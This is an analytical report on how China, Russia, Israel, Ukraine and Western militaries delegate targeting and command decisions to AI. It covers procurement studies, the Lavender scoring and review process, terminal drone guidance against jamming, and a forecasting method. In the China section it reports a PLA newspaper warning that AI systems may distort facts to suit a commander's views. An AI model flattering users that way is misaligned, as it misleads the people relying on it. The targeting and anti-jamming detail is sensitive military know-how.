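| Germany: planned strikes | Recommends (medium) | Informs (low) | Staff using AI to nominate most targets in a large exercise |
| Germany: defence of bases and ships | Acts unless vetoed (low) | Recommends (low) | Published operating rules for automatic modes |

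All three militaries have the same formal level of delegation for planned strikes, so a forecast based only on policy documents would show almost no difference between them. They probably differ in reliance, for which the evidence is weakest. The United States ranks higher mainly because of the speed and volume of the Iran campaign, and neither Britain nor Germany has fought a comparable campaign with such software. Some of the apparent cultural gap may therefore exist only because the United States is at war and the other two are not.

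Patriot allows a cleaner comparison than policy statements do, because the German air force and the U.S. Army both operate it. If, in joint exercises against the same simulated missiles, German crews kept the system in manual mode and American crews left it on automatic, neither the equipment nor the threat could explain the difference. Law and national orders still could, so a researcher would also need to know whether the crews were free to choose the mode.

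## Reading China and Russia

Outsiders can't see which mode a Chinese or Russian crew chooses on its launcher, so they have to infer what officers do on duty from dismissals and promotions, procurement notices, military journals and official newspapers. China is still the main test of the substitution argument, because its leader clearly distrusts many of his generals and his military is pursuing AI quickly. If the argument is right, Beijing should be using software to take decisions away from its officers.

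### Party control and the purges

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the Chinese state. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which is at the top of the PLA's command structure. Military Times' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) explains that commissars, the party's political officers, share command with regular officers at every level, from army headquarters to submarines on patrol. According to Wirth's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* (2025), the need for a loyal military also permeates the PLA's organizational culture.

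Xi appointed six men to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and five of them had been purged by late January 2026. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes the last two, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, as the only men left at the top with substantial operational experience. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported in September that the party had expelled both. The party expelled another 33 people on 29 October, according to Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*. The only commission member left besides Xi is Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Wright (2026), in *China’s Military Purges Accelerate*, noted in November that he led the purges and has since joined the Politburo.

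Xi has appointed newly promoted generals to key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seem to hold many other senior roles, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

The purges are useful evidence of distrust because they don't depend on anything the PLA has done with AI. But they don't show whether Xi mainly doubts his officers' loyalty or their skill, and each doubt would lead him to want different software. A leader worried about skill would give officers tools that help them decide, and might let them overrule the tools as their skill improves. A leader worried about disloyalty would keep control of the system in the capital and stop officers from overriding it.

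The evidence that Chinese leaders doubt their officers' skill is older and more explicit. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) describes the "five incapables", a criticism Chinese military leaders began making in 2015 that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The PLA's debate about AI in command intensified a year later, after the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at Go. Doubts about officers therefore preceded the interest in AI, as the substitution argument requires, whereas the 2026 purges came too late to have caused that interest. Kania adds that a decade of more realistic training has brought real progress.

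The case for fear of disloyalty as a motive is more speculative. Nouwens (2025) suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Chinese leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to guard against disloyal officers if corruption continues at high ranks, but does not present this as current policy.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The military uses these notices to tell companies what it wants to buy. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, then read a large subset themselves.

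Many requests were for software that combines data from different sensors to find ships, submarines and ground targets. Others were for systems that forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media, or support commanders' plans. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

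The researchers link this demand to distrust of officers, but with varying confidence. In their summary, they say the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, but in their takeaways they say only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for that reason. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), their Foreign Affairs article, they write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to weak, inexperienced officers.

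The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Procurement notices describe what software should do, but rarely why the buyer wants it. The researchers also didn't count requests by task, so we can't tell whether decision support makes up a larger share of AI purchases in China than elsewhere. Several requests closely resemble American programs. The United States is buying targeting software without any comparable purge of its generals, so large volumes of sensor data and a strong rival may be reason enough for China to buy it too. The tools for forecasting unrest abroad are more distinctive, but they mostly inform leaders rather than replace an officer's judgement in battle.

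The requests also don't show what units ended up using. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and Chinese news media published between January 2024 and July 2025. The review found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the cycle from observation to action. It lists the use of AI to make up for officers' shortcomings as a question for future research.

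Wang and colleagues also found no PLA articles about making military AI "politically reliable", although other Chinese agencies regulate what AI may say about the PLA. They suggest the PLA may assume its systems will follow the party line. If China's regime wanted machines because it distrusted people, it might be expected to worry more about the machines' loyalty, although it could be doing so in secret.

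### What the PLA's newspaper prints

Lim examines the substitution argument using the People's Liberation Army Daily, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper. From more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, he used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of words and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

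| Articles in the newspaper | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share of AI articles that assert it | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The assertion became more common largely because the number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The share of those articles that made the assertion rose only slightly. The official position looks steady, and it began too early to have been a response to the 2026 purges.

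Keyword counts can't distinguish a firm principle from a passing phrase. An article predicting that people will move from "in the loop" to "out of the loop" might count as supporting human authority. Lim accepts that his numbers show how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways, and that they can't replace a close reading of each article.

The newspaper contains almost no support for replacing commanders with AI. Its writers argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim concludes that if Xi is replacing commanders with AI, he is imposing the change on a military that has publicly argued against it, and that this is a reason to doubt it will work.

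An official newspaper may be weak evidence for that conclusion. It prints only what has been authorized, so its articles show the approved position but not what officers privately think or do. Xi chairs the commission that publishes it. He may accept that people should keep formal authority, or he may see nothing to gain from printing anything else. If he planned to use software to overrule his generals, he would be unlikely to announce it there.

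CSET's evidence and Lim's therefore conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper is evidence about formal authority, while the procurement notices show interest in tools that could increase actual reliance. Neither study measures how often Chinese officers reject an AI recommendation, which would settle the matter.

The formal position could also change. Kania finds that PLA writers have been more pragmatic about command than their American and NATO counterparts. They ask which combination of people and machines works best, and are less inclined to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

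### Fearful reports and bad data

Lim also argues that the purges could undermine the AI meant to make up for them. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to report only good news. Decision-support systems that draw on readiness reports, supply records or personnel files would then use this skewed information as if it were accurate.

Suppose ten brigades each have 100 launchers, of which 60 work, but every commander reports that 90 work. Planning software that relies on these reports would calculate that firing 540 missiles at once takes six brigades, but those six could fire only 360.

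Officers' fear does less harm to systems that work mainly from sensors, because it doesn't change what a satellite image shows. Lim therefore expects less damage to targeting, computer vision and undersea tracking. But people test those systems, and a frightened officer might exaggerate how well a target recognizer performed.

China's leaders know that false reporting exists. Disciplinary regulations the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". About 340 of the newspaper's articles mention data quality alongside AI, but Lim found none that linked pressure on officers to the data that military AI would use. He can't tell whether the writers have missed the problem or can't print it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign.

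They can discuss safer versions of the problem. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu reports on an article in the same newspaper warning that AI systems may distort facts to suit a commander's existing views. The article attributes this to how developers train the systems and how users respond to them.

The argument implies that the Chinese military should delegate most in identifying objects and choosing targets, where sensors supply the data. It also suggests that fear of blame could increase reliance on AI. If a decision goes wrong, an officer can blame the software only if he followed it. A commander and a commissar who disagree might also settle on the software's recommendation, because neither would have to defend it alone. But officers who fear blame could instead pass every hard decision up to headquarters, and there is no public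 evidence on which response is more common.

### Mission command or faster central command

The PLA is debating whether to trust its junior officers more. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a RAND study of Chinese military writings on command. Some PLA researchers argue that new technology and large amounts of data will overload human decision-makers, so lower commanders should decide more for themselves. Beijing's preference for political control discourages this. Wirth similarly argues that Xi's centralization of power conflicts with the mission command that PLA doctrine prescribes.

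RAND's researchers expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely, and they describe three possible futures:

- **Full adoption:** Beijing trusts its officers with more authority, and decisions become faster and harder for an enemy to disrupt.
- **Stunted adoption:** Top leaders support the idea, but mid-level commanders don't trust their subordinates. Senior commanders increasingly bypass the headquarters in between, while some units go beyond the authority they have.
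- **Continued centralization:** Political control remains the priority, and decisions stay slow and inflexible.

The researchers warn that even under full adoption, shared command with commissars and a habit of micromanagement could leave front-line units with only nominal autonomy.

Full adoption would probably make delegation to AI vary from unit to unit, while continued centralization would keep it more uniform. The stunted version would be the hardest to forecast, because a captain might officially control the settings until a general intervened.

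AI and mission command are also alternative ways to relieve an overloaded headquarters, which can either let more officers decide or use software to process information faster and keep the decisions for itself. The party has a strong reason to prefer software. *The PLA and Mission Command* describes leaders, commissars and soldiers who must increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decision-making. This is a mild form of substitution, since AI removes the need to trust junior officers but may leave generals in charge.

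The PLA need not delegate to AI to the same extent in all its units. Kania finds that its regional commands seem to be training to control joint operations centrally while giving officers on the spot more initiative. An air-defence network and an infantry company could end up delegating quite differently.

### Russia's science of command

Soviet officers treated command as a science, which they called troop control (*upravlenie voiskami*). Staffs used tables and formulas to calculate how many guns a breakthrough needed or how quickly a division could advance, and they compared the two sides' strength in a "correlation of forces". Under this system of detailed command, the commander then decided, and lower units carried out the decision with practised drills.

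Calculation of this kind suits computers. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) traces Russian ideas about military AI to Soviet automated command systems, known by the Russian initials ASU. The most developed of these follow fixed rules and don't learn. Russian writers hope AI will go further by handling incomplete information and rapidly changing situations.

If routine makes a task easier to automate, as Lindsay argues, Russia should be ready to delegate a lot of staff work. But Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian writers generally give AI only a supporting role in command. Those writers also expect autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years and usually reject "terminator" androids. A long tradition of calculating decisions seems to have made them comfortable with using computers for staff work, but not with letting them command.

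Practice has also lagged behind theory. Puranen and Kukkola note that while Russian scholars wrote about futuristic wars, the armed forces continued to prepare for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many units communicated over unencrypted radios and mobile phones. Senior officers went to the front to sort out problems, and several generals died there. Commanders can't automate much of a headquarters' work without knowing where their battalions are.

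False reporting has been a problem in Russia too. In November 2024, Russian media reported that General Gennady Anashkin had lost command of the southern group of forces, after war bloggers accused his command of falsely claiming to have captured villages near Siversk. Fear of superiors can therefore corrupt a military's data even without a purge as large as China's.

In late 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still considered AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war. Some weapons may be exceptions, such as the Lancet attack drone, though analysts disagree about how autonomous it is.

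### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's best-known automated system was less automatic than its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leaders in Moscow. Most accounts of Perimeter describe something like this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership or the General Staff switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, seismic shocks and radiation.
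3. If the system detected explosions and had lost contact with the General Staff, it passed launch authority to a few duty officers in a protected bunker.
4. If those officers decided to retaliate, they fired command rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

According to some accounts, designers also considered a version of Perimeter that needed no officers in the bunker, and Soviet leaders rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but little is public about how it works now.

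In terms of the delegation grid, Perimeter was designed to identify an attack within preset limits and leave the launch decision to people. Fear that a first strike would kill the leadership explains this design better than distrust of officers does. Substitution may still explain part of it, because Perimeter bypassed much of the chain of command between Moscow and the missiles.

### What the two militaries share

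Puranen and Kukkola compared Chinese and Russian writing about AI from 2014 to 2024 and identified six core assumptions in the Chinese debate and seven in the Russian one. Writers in both countries expect AI to improve sensors, weapons and command, and believe that whoever adopts it first will gain a decisive advantage. They also measure their countries against American systems and fear falling behind.

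Chinese and Russian writers disagree about how much AI will change warfare. Chinese writers expect commanders and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence", and predict that groups of people and small unmanned systems will replace large units. Two of them, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, suggested in 2021 that drones would increasingly operate outside human control around the 2050s, and that AI would eventually command whole formations. Russian writers look less far ahead and say little about reorganizing their forces. They more often treat AI as a threat to strategic stability and national sovereignty, whereas Chinese writers see a chance to overtake the United States.

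This comparison suggests that "authoritarian militaries" is a weak category for forecasting. Both countries have centralized regimes, Marxist influences on their military thought and a habit of detailed command, but their military writers want different things from AI. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power and Russia's attachment to Cold War ideas may explain the difference. Resources could also explain it, because China has a much stronger AI industry and Russia increasingly depends on Chinese technology. Because the comparison draws on what officers and scholars write, it is better evidence of each military's ambitions for AI than of how far it delegates decisions to AI.

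### Placing both on the delegation grid

The placements below are judgements for late 2026. They don't cover the weapons Russia is trying out in Ukraine, which are a special case. The confidence labels mean the same as in the table for the United States and its allies.

| Decision | China: formal authority | China: actual reliance | Russia: formal authority | Russia: actual reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
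| Identifying objects | Recommends (low) | Acts unless vetoed (low) | Recommends (low) | Recommends (low) |
| Choosing targets: planned strikes | Recommends (medium) | Recommends (low) | Recommends (low) | Informs (low) |
| Choosing targets: ships' last defence against missiles | Acts unless vetoed (medium) | Acts unless vetoed (medium) | Acts unless vetoed (medium) | Acts unless vetoed (low) |
| Allocating forces and supplies | Recommends (medium) | Recommends (low) | Informs (low) | Informs (low) |
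| Planning operations | Recommends (low) | Informs (low) | Informs (medium) | Informs (medium) |
| Going to war or using nuclear weapons | Informs (medium) | Informs (medium) | Informs (medium) | Informs (medium) |

China ranks above Russia in several rows, mainly because it has more software and is experimenting with it faster. Neither country's distrust of its officers changes any placement by a full level. Ship defences rank high for both countries because a missile may leave a crew only seconds to react, as on American and British ships. Perimeter does not raise Russia's nuclear placement because, in most accounts, officers still decide whether to launch.

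A change in who controls the software would be better evidence of substitution in China. For example, a manual or procurement notice might show that a headquarters can change a ship's firing mode and that the captain can't change it back. If such controls appeared first in the units that had lost the most officers to the purges, distrust would explain them better than the American threat, which the other units face too. If the PLA instead gave captains the override and trained them to use it, that would be evidence against substitution, even if the ships became more automated.

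## Reading Israel and Ukraine: delegation during war

Israel and Ukraine, unlike China, have used AI in long wars, so there are accounts of how their personnel used it. But war may lead any military to delegate heavily, so heavy delegation in those accounts may not reflect anything particular to these two.

If war overrides culture, a military should delegate many more decisions to AI soon after fighting starts, before its culture has had time to change. Militaries with different cultures should also end up delegating similar decisions when they face the same pressures. We can test the first prediction against Israel's war in Gaza, and the second against Ukraine and Russia, which use similar drones on the same front.

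### The Gospel and Lavender

In earlier conflicts the Israeli air force ran out of targets after a few weeks. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, by the analyst Noah Sylvia, explains that Israel therefore announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a bank of targets in advance. Hundreds of soldiers and analysts work there, combining drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data.

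The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is an AI system that reportedly uses this intelligence to suggest buildings to attack and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. An analyst confirms each suggestion and a commander approves or rejects it. Sylvia adds that military lawyers must sign off on every target. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said the Gospel found targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

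Lavender marks people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. In their account, it worked roughly like this:

1. The military trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so that it learned which features they shared.
2. Lavender compared these features with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
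3. Officers set a threshold. Anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
4. An officer checked the name, and staff assessed the expected harm to civilians.
5. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when the person entered the family home, and the air force bombed it.

The dispute is mainly about the officer's check of Lavender's selections. The officers said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Personnel then reviewed several hundred of its selections by hand and found that it had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure the target was a man.

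The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They described the system to the Guardian as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

### Review times and thresholds

The two accounts differ partly because the IDF describes formal authority, meaning what its directives require, while the officers describe actual reliance on AI. Both could be accurate if the directives required an independent check and a 20-second check counted as one.

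Other parts of the accounts do conflict. The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's elite signals intelligence unit, described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and that the military had used in 2021 to find Hamas missile squad commanders. The lecture is good evidence against the IDF's broadest denial, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking names in 2023. The speaker also insisted that people make the final decisions.

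Sylvia initially doubted that the IDF would give AI so large a role, but in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. He concluded that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and cautioned that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

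The score threshold may have mattered as much as the review time. One senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. The 90 percent figure came from a sample of earlier selections, so it may not have held after the army lowered the threshold. Suppose 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 10 percent of them were not militants. Suppose also that the lower threshold added 17,000 people, and 30 percent of them were not militants. The list would then contain 7,100 mistakes, while an officer who still assumed a 10 percent error rate would expect 3,700.

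Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short checks. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or less than three weeks for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. A half-hour check would still be much lighter than the army's old process, but commanders seem to have had some choice about how much error to accept.

### Culture or orders

Culture helps explain why Lavender was available. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200 called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and proposed a machine to produce targets. So an influential intelligence unit wanted to automate this work before the war. Lavender's spread also fits Adamsky's picture of Israelis as practical people who put theory second. The army tried the tool, checked a sample and made it standard within weeks.

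Junior initiative explains much less. The officers said the army asked them to treat the software's selections almost as orders, while superiors shouted for more targets. They did not describe deciding for themselves to trust the software. This is closer to detailed command than to mission command. The experiment on Israeli military personnel found no automation bias, which also suggests that the reliance came from procedure and pressure rather than a general readiness to believe machines.

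Changes in the rules best explain the timing. In earlier wars, Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and the list contained a few dozen names. Officers told the Guardian that several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army reportedly made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Two officers said it also allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, although it had previously allowed none for low-ranking targets. The IDF denies setting such limits by category. If the officers are right, people made these decisions, which would have led to many more civilian deaths even if the list had been compiled by hand.

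The army also changed how it treated error. Officers came under pressure when they produced too few targets, while the army accepted that a percentage of targets would be wrong. One officer thought it was worth an analyst's time to check a senior commander but not a junior militant. The same military was targeting both in the same war, so organizational culture can't explain the difference in checking.

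Another officer gave a reason that resembles the substitution argument, though it came from lower in the ranks. He said of Lavender, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier," and explained that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### Delta and Brave1

Ukraine's main shortage has been soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent.

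Ukrainian units share information through Delta, a battle-management system that combines drone video, satellite images and troops' reports on one digital map. On the delegation grid, Delta mostly informs, but it also gives developers organized data for training target-recognition software. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says Russia is still trying to develop something comparable. According to Forces News, Ukraine's archive of drone footage contained 228 years of video in 2024.

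Brave1 is a government-backed pipeline that moves commercial technology such as drones, AI vision systems and jammers into combat. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that this can take only weeks, partly because developers work close to the units and update their software as the fighting changes. Volunteers also raise money for specific equipment, bypassing normal procurement.

### Guidance in the last 500 metres

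The most common form of AI on Ukrainian attack drones takes over at the end of a flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use:

1. A pilot watches the drone's video and flies it toward the target by radio.
2. The pilot selects the target on the screen, and the onboard computer locks on to it.
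3. The pilot lets go of the controls. The computer tracks the target's image and steers the drone for up to the last 500 metres.

This is useful against jamming because a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If a pilot is ten kilometres from the target and a jammer of equal power sits beside the target, the drone receives both signals at the same strength halfway there. When it is 500 metres from the target, the jammer's signal is about 360 times as strong as the pilot's. A computer on the drone can steer without a radio signal, so jamming can't stop it. The Kyiv Independent compares the technology to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera.

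The pilot has still chosen the target, but may lose the chance to change course. At 90 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, and a pilot whose radio link has failed can't call off the attack if a civilian appears.

Jamming also doesn't force a military to delegate, because a pilot can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio. Both sides use such drones, although the cable has its own drawbacks. The shortage of soldiers is a stronger reason to delegate more, because a drone that flies itself for 20 seconds still needs a pilot for the rest of its flight. One Ukrainian developer hopes to let one person run many attacks at once, which would require drones that find targets themselves.

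### How much autonomy is routine in late 2026

This kind of guidance is now routine. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that short-range drones began using it on a large scale in 2025. In spring 2026, it spread to drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

Ukraine claims that AI-assisted strikes increased tenfold in 2026, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026). Without a starting figure, this could mean a rise from 0.5 to 5 percent of strikes or from 5 to 50 percent. According to the same summary, operators set parameters before launch, and the drone then helps find and classify targets. If nobody then confirms the individual target, the drone is acting on its own within those parameters.

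There is much less evidence of drones choosing their own targets. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, but that its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. The outlet also recounts a drone engineer's claim that, about two years earlier, ten quadcopters with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut and hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. In Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), the engineer says the attack was a test that never led to wider use.

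A Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the debris showed the drone had chosen its target itself. Debris shows what the software could do more reliably than what an operator did on that flight, but the case is a reason to be less sure that Russian operators always choose the targets.

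AI's unreliability limits both sides. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI still missed many targets that human pilots spotted. AI for headquarters is less mature than AI for guidance, since in September Ukraine was still testing a system for staff work and predicting Russian manoeuvres, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*.

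### Does constraint speed adoption?

Ruzic offers an explanation that relies on procurement more than on culture. He compares three models and treats Ukraine as a separate wartime system:

| Model | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance-optimized (Western) | Thorough testing and legal review | Five to ten years from concept to deployment |
| Battlefield-validated (Russian) | Cheap weapons that engineers modify within weeks | Lower reliability and little ethical oversight |
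| Systematically extractive (Chinese) | Commercial technology combined with fast fielding | None that he identifies; he infers the model from public signs |
| Wartime adoption (Ukrainian) | New technology in combat within weeks | Depends on a threat to national survival |

He argues that constraints made Russia faster by forcing it to value speed and low cost over perfection. His main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent.

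That rate is probably too high. Trackers rely heavily on published videos, and Russia has little reason to publish its misses. If 2,000 unsuccessful attacks never appeared online, the true rate would be about 45 percent. Even then, a hit would cost roughly $66,000, far less than the $300,000 per target in Ruzic's example of an American Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets. His argument about cost can therefore hold even if the reported hit rate is much too high.

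The argument about constraint is weaker. Russia was at war as well as under sanctions, so its speed could have come from combat experience. It also still had Western electronics. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-related components in recovered Russian drones and systems, more than half of them from US-based companies. By Ruzic's own account, China is fast without being poor. He replies that rich militaries can choose habits that others adopted out of necessity, but that would make organization the better predictor and constraint only one way to acquire those habits.

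A high hit rate also does not show that the Lancet selected its own target. In the January 2026 strike that Ruzic describes, reconnaissance drones sent the target's coordinates before the Lancet attacked, although he writes that Russian algorithms select targets without meaningful human review. Stepanenko finds that Russian operators generally still choose the target and the drone then pursues it.

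How quickly a military procures AI need not match how much it delegates. Ukraine's pipeline quickly delivered guidance that leaves the choice of target to a pilot. In the officers' account of Lavender, the Israeli army delegated far more within two weeks by changing its instructions for software it already had.

### What changed and what stayed distinctive

These placements use the same confidence labels as the earlier tables. Israel's placements are for late 2023, the period the officers described, and the others are for late 2026.

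| Choosing targets | Formal authority | Actual reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Israel: suspected junior militants | Recommends (high) | Acts unless vetoed (medium) |
| Israel: senior commanders | Recommends (high) | Recommends (low) |
| Ukraine: short-range attack drones | Recommends (high) | Informs (medium) |
| Ukraine: drones with automatic target recognition | Recommends (medium) | Recommends (low) |
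| Russia: attack drones | Recommends (low) | Informs (low) |

The first prediction holds fairly well for Israel, where reliance on AI seems to have increased much faster than culture could change. Formal authority changed less, because the IDF still requires a person to examine and approve each target. The second prediction holds for the end of a drone's flight, since Ukraine and Russia both let software steer after a person picks the target. But Ukraine relies on small firms, volunteers and shared data to develop its drones, while Russia is better at mass-producing a successful design. Wealth and political control could explain this difference as well as military culture could.

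Israel and Ukraine also delegated different work to AI. Israel used it mainly to produce targets at headquarters, while Ukraine used it mainly to get drones through jamming. Unit 8200's influence and Ukraine's volunteer networks probably contributed to this difference, as did the task each military faced. Israel had watched Gaza closely for years, and because it controlled the air above, its aircraft had little need for protection from jamming. Ukraine has to find moving vehicles along a 700-mile front with too few soldiers.

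The IDF's practice in peacetime would help separate these explanations. If it restored its longer checks once demand for targets fell, the pressure of war would explain the short ones, but if officers still kept the 20-second check, it would have become part of the organization's culture.

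## Turning the evidence into a probability

The tables for Israel, Ukraine and the other militaries estimate how much each one has delegated so far. A government deciding where to station troops in 2029 also needs to know how likely a rival is to go further. Suppose the rival is Country Y, an invented state, and the question is: *By 31 December 2030, will credible evidence show that Country Y's army has used AI that attacks crewed targets without a person approving each attack, outside close-in defence?*

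A crewed target is a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people inside. Close-in defence means firing at something that is attacking the ship, base or vehicle the weapon protects. The question excludes close-in defence because several militaries already let machines do it, so counting it would make a yes too easy to reach. As with Country X's navy, permission to attack anything in an area does not count as approval.

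### What counts as proof

A forecasting question can set too strict a standard of proof to reveal much. In *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about lethal attacks on people, and a yes required a statement from someone with authority to speak on the matter. The final crowd forecast in one month-long scoring period was 0 percent. An administrator later voided the question. Even if correct, that forecast would have revealed little about American practice, because a military can use a weapon for years without acknowledging it.

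A standard of evidence can also be too loose. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats both the 2024 Ukrainian drone test near Bakhmut and the July 2026 Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as established. The evidence for the first is much weaker. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that the claim comes from one drone developer and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

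Ukrainian experts examined wreckage from the Zaporizhzhia strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes their findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its onboard computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate and code indicating which kinds of targets it had been trained to recognize. These findings come from one side in the war, although American reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones.

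For Country Y, a yes therefore requires either an admission by its government or physical evidence that investigators from outside the war have examined. The Ukrainian test would fail this standard. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike comes close to meeting it, but the strike would not count because a petrol station is not a crewed target. According to Meduza, an operator probably sent the drone toward the station and the software then picked something there, such as a propane tank.

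Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had more evidence partly because some of the drones failed to explode. An army with more reliable fuses could use drones the same way and leave much less evidence.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of cases similar to the one being forecast. The forecaster uses how often the event happened in those cases as a starting probability, called the prior, before considering what is special about this case.

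Suppose 15 militaries own attack drones that can recognize targets. By a strict count, none of them has met the standard set for Country Y. A lenient count might include three cases: Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian test and the disputed Kargu-2 attacks in Libya.

A common correction for so few cases is to add one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. The strict count then gives 1 in 17, or 6 percent, and the lenient count gives 4 in 17, or 24 percent. The forecast here is 20 percent, near the top of that range, because the technology is getting cheaper.

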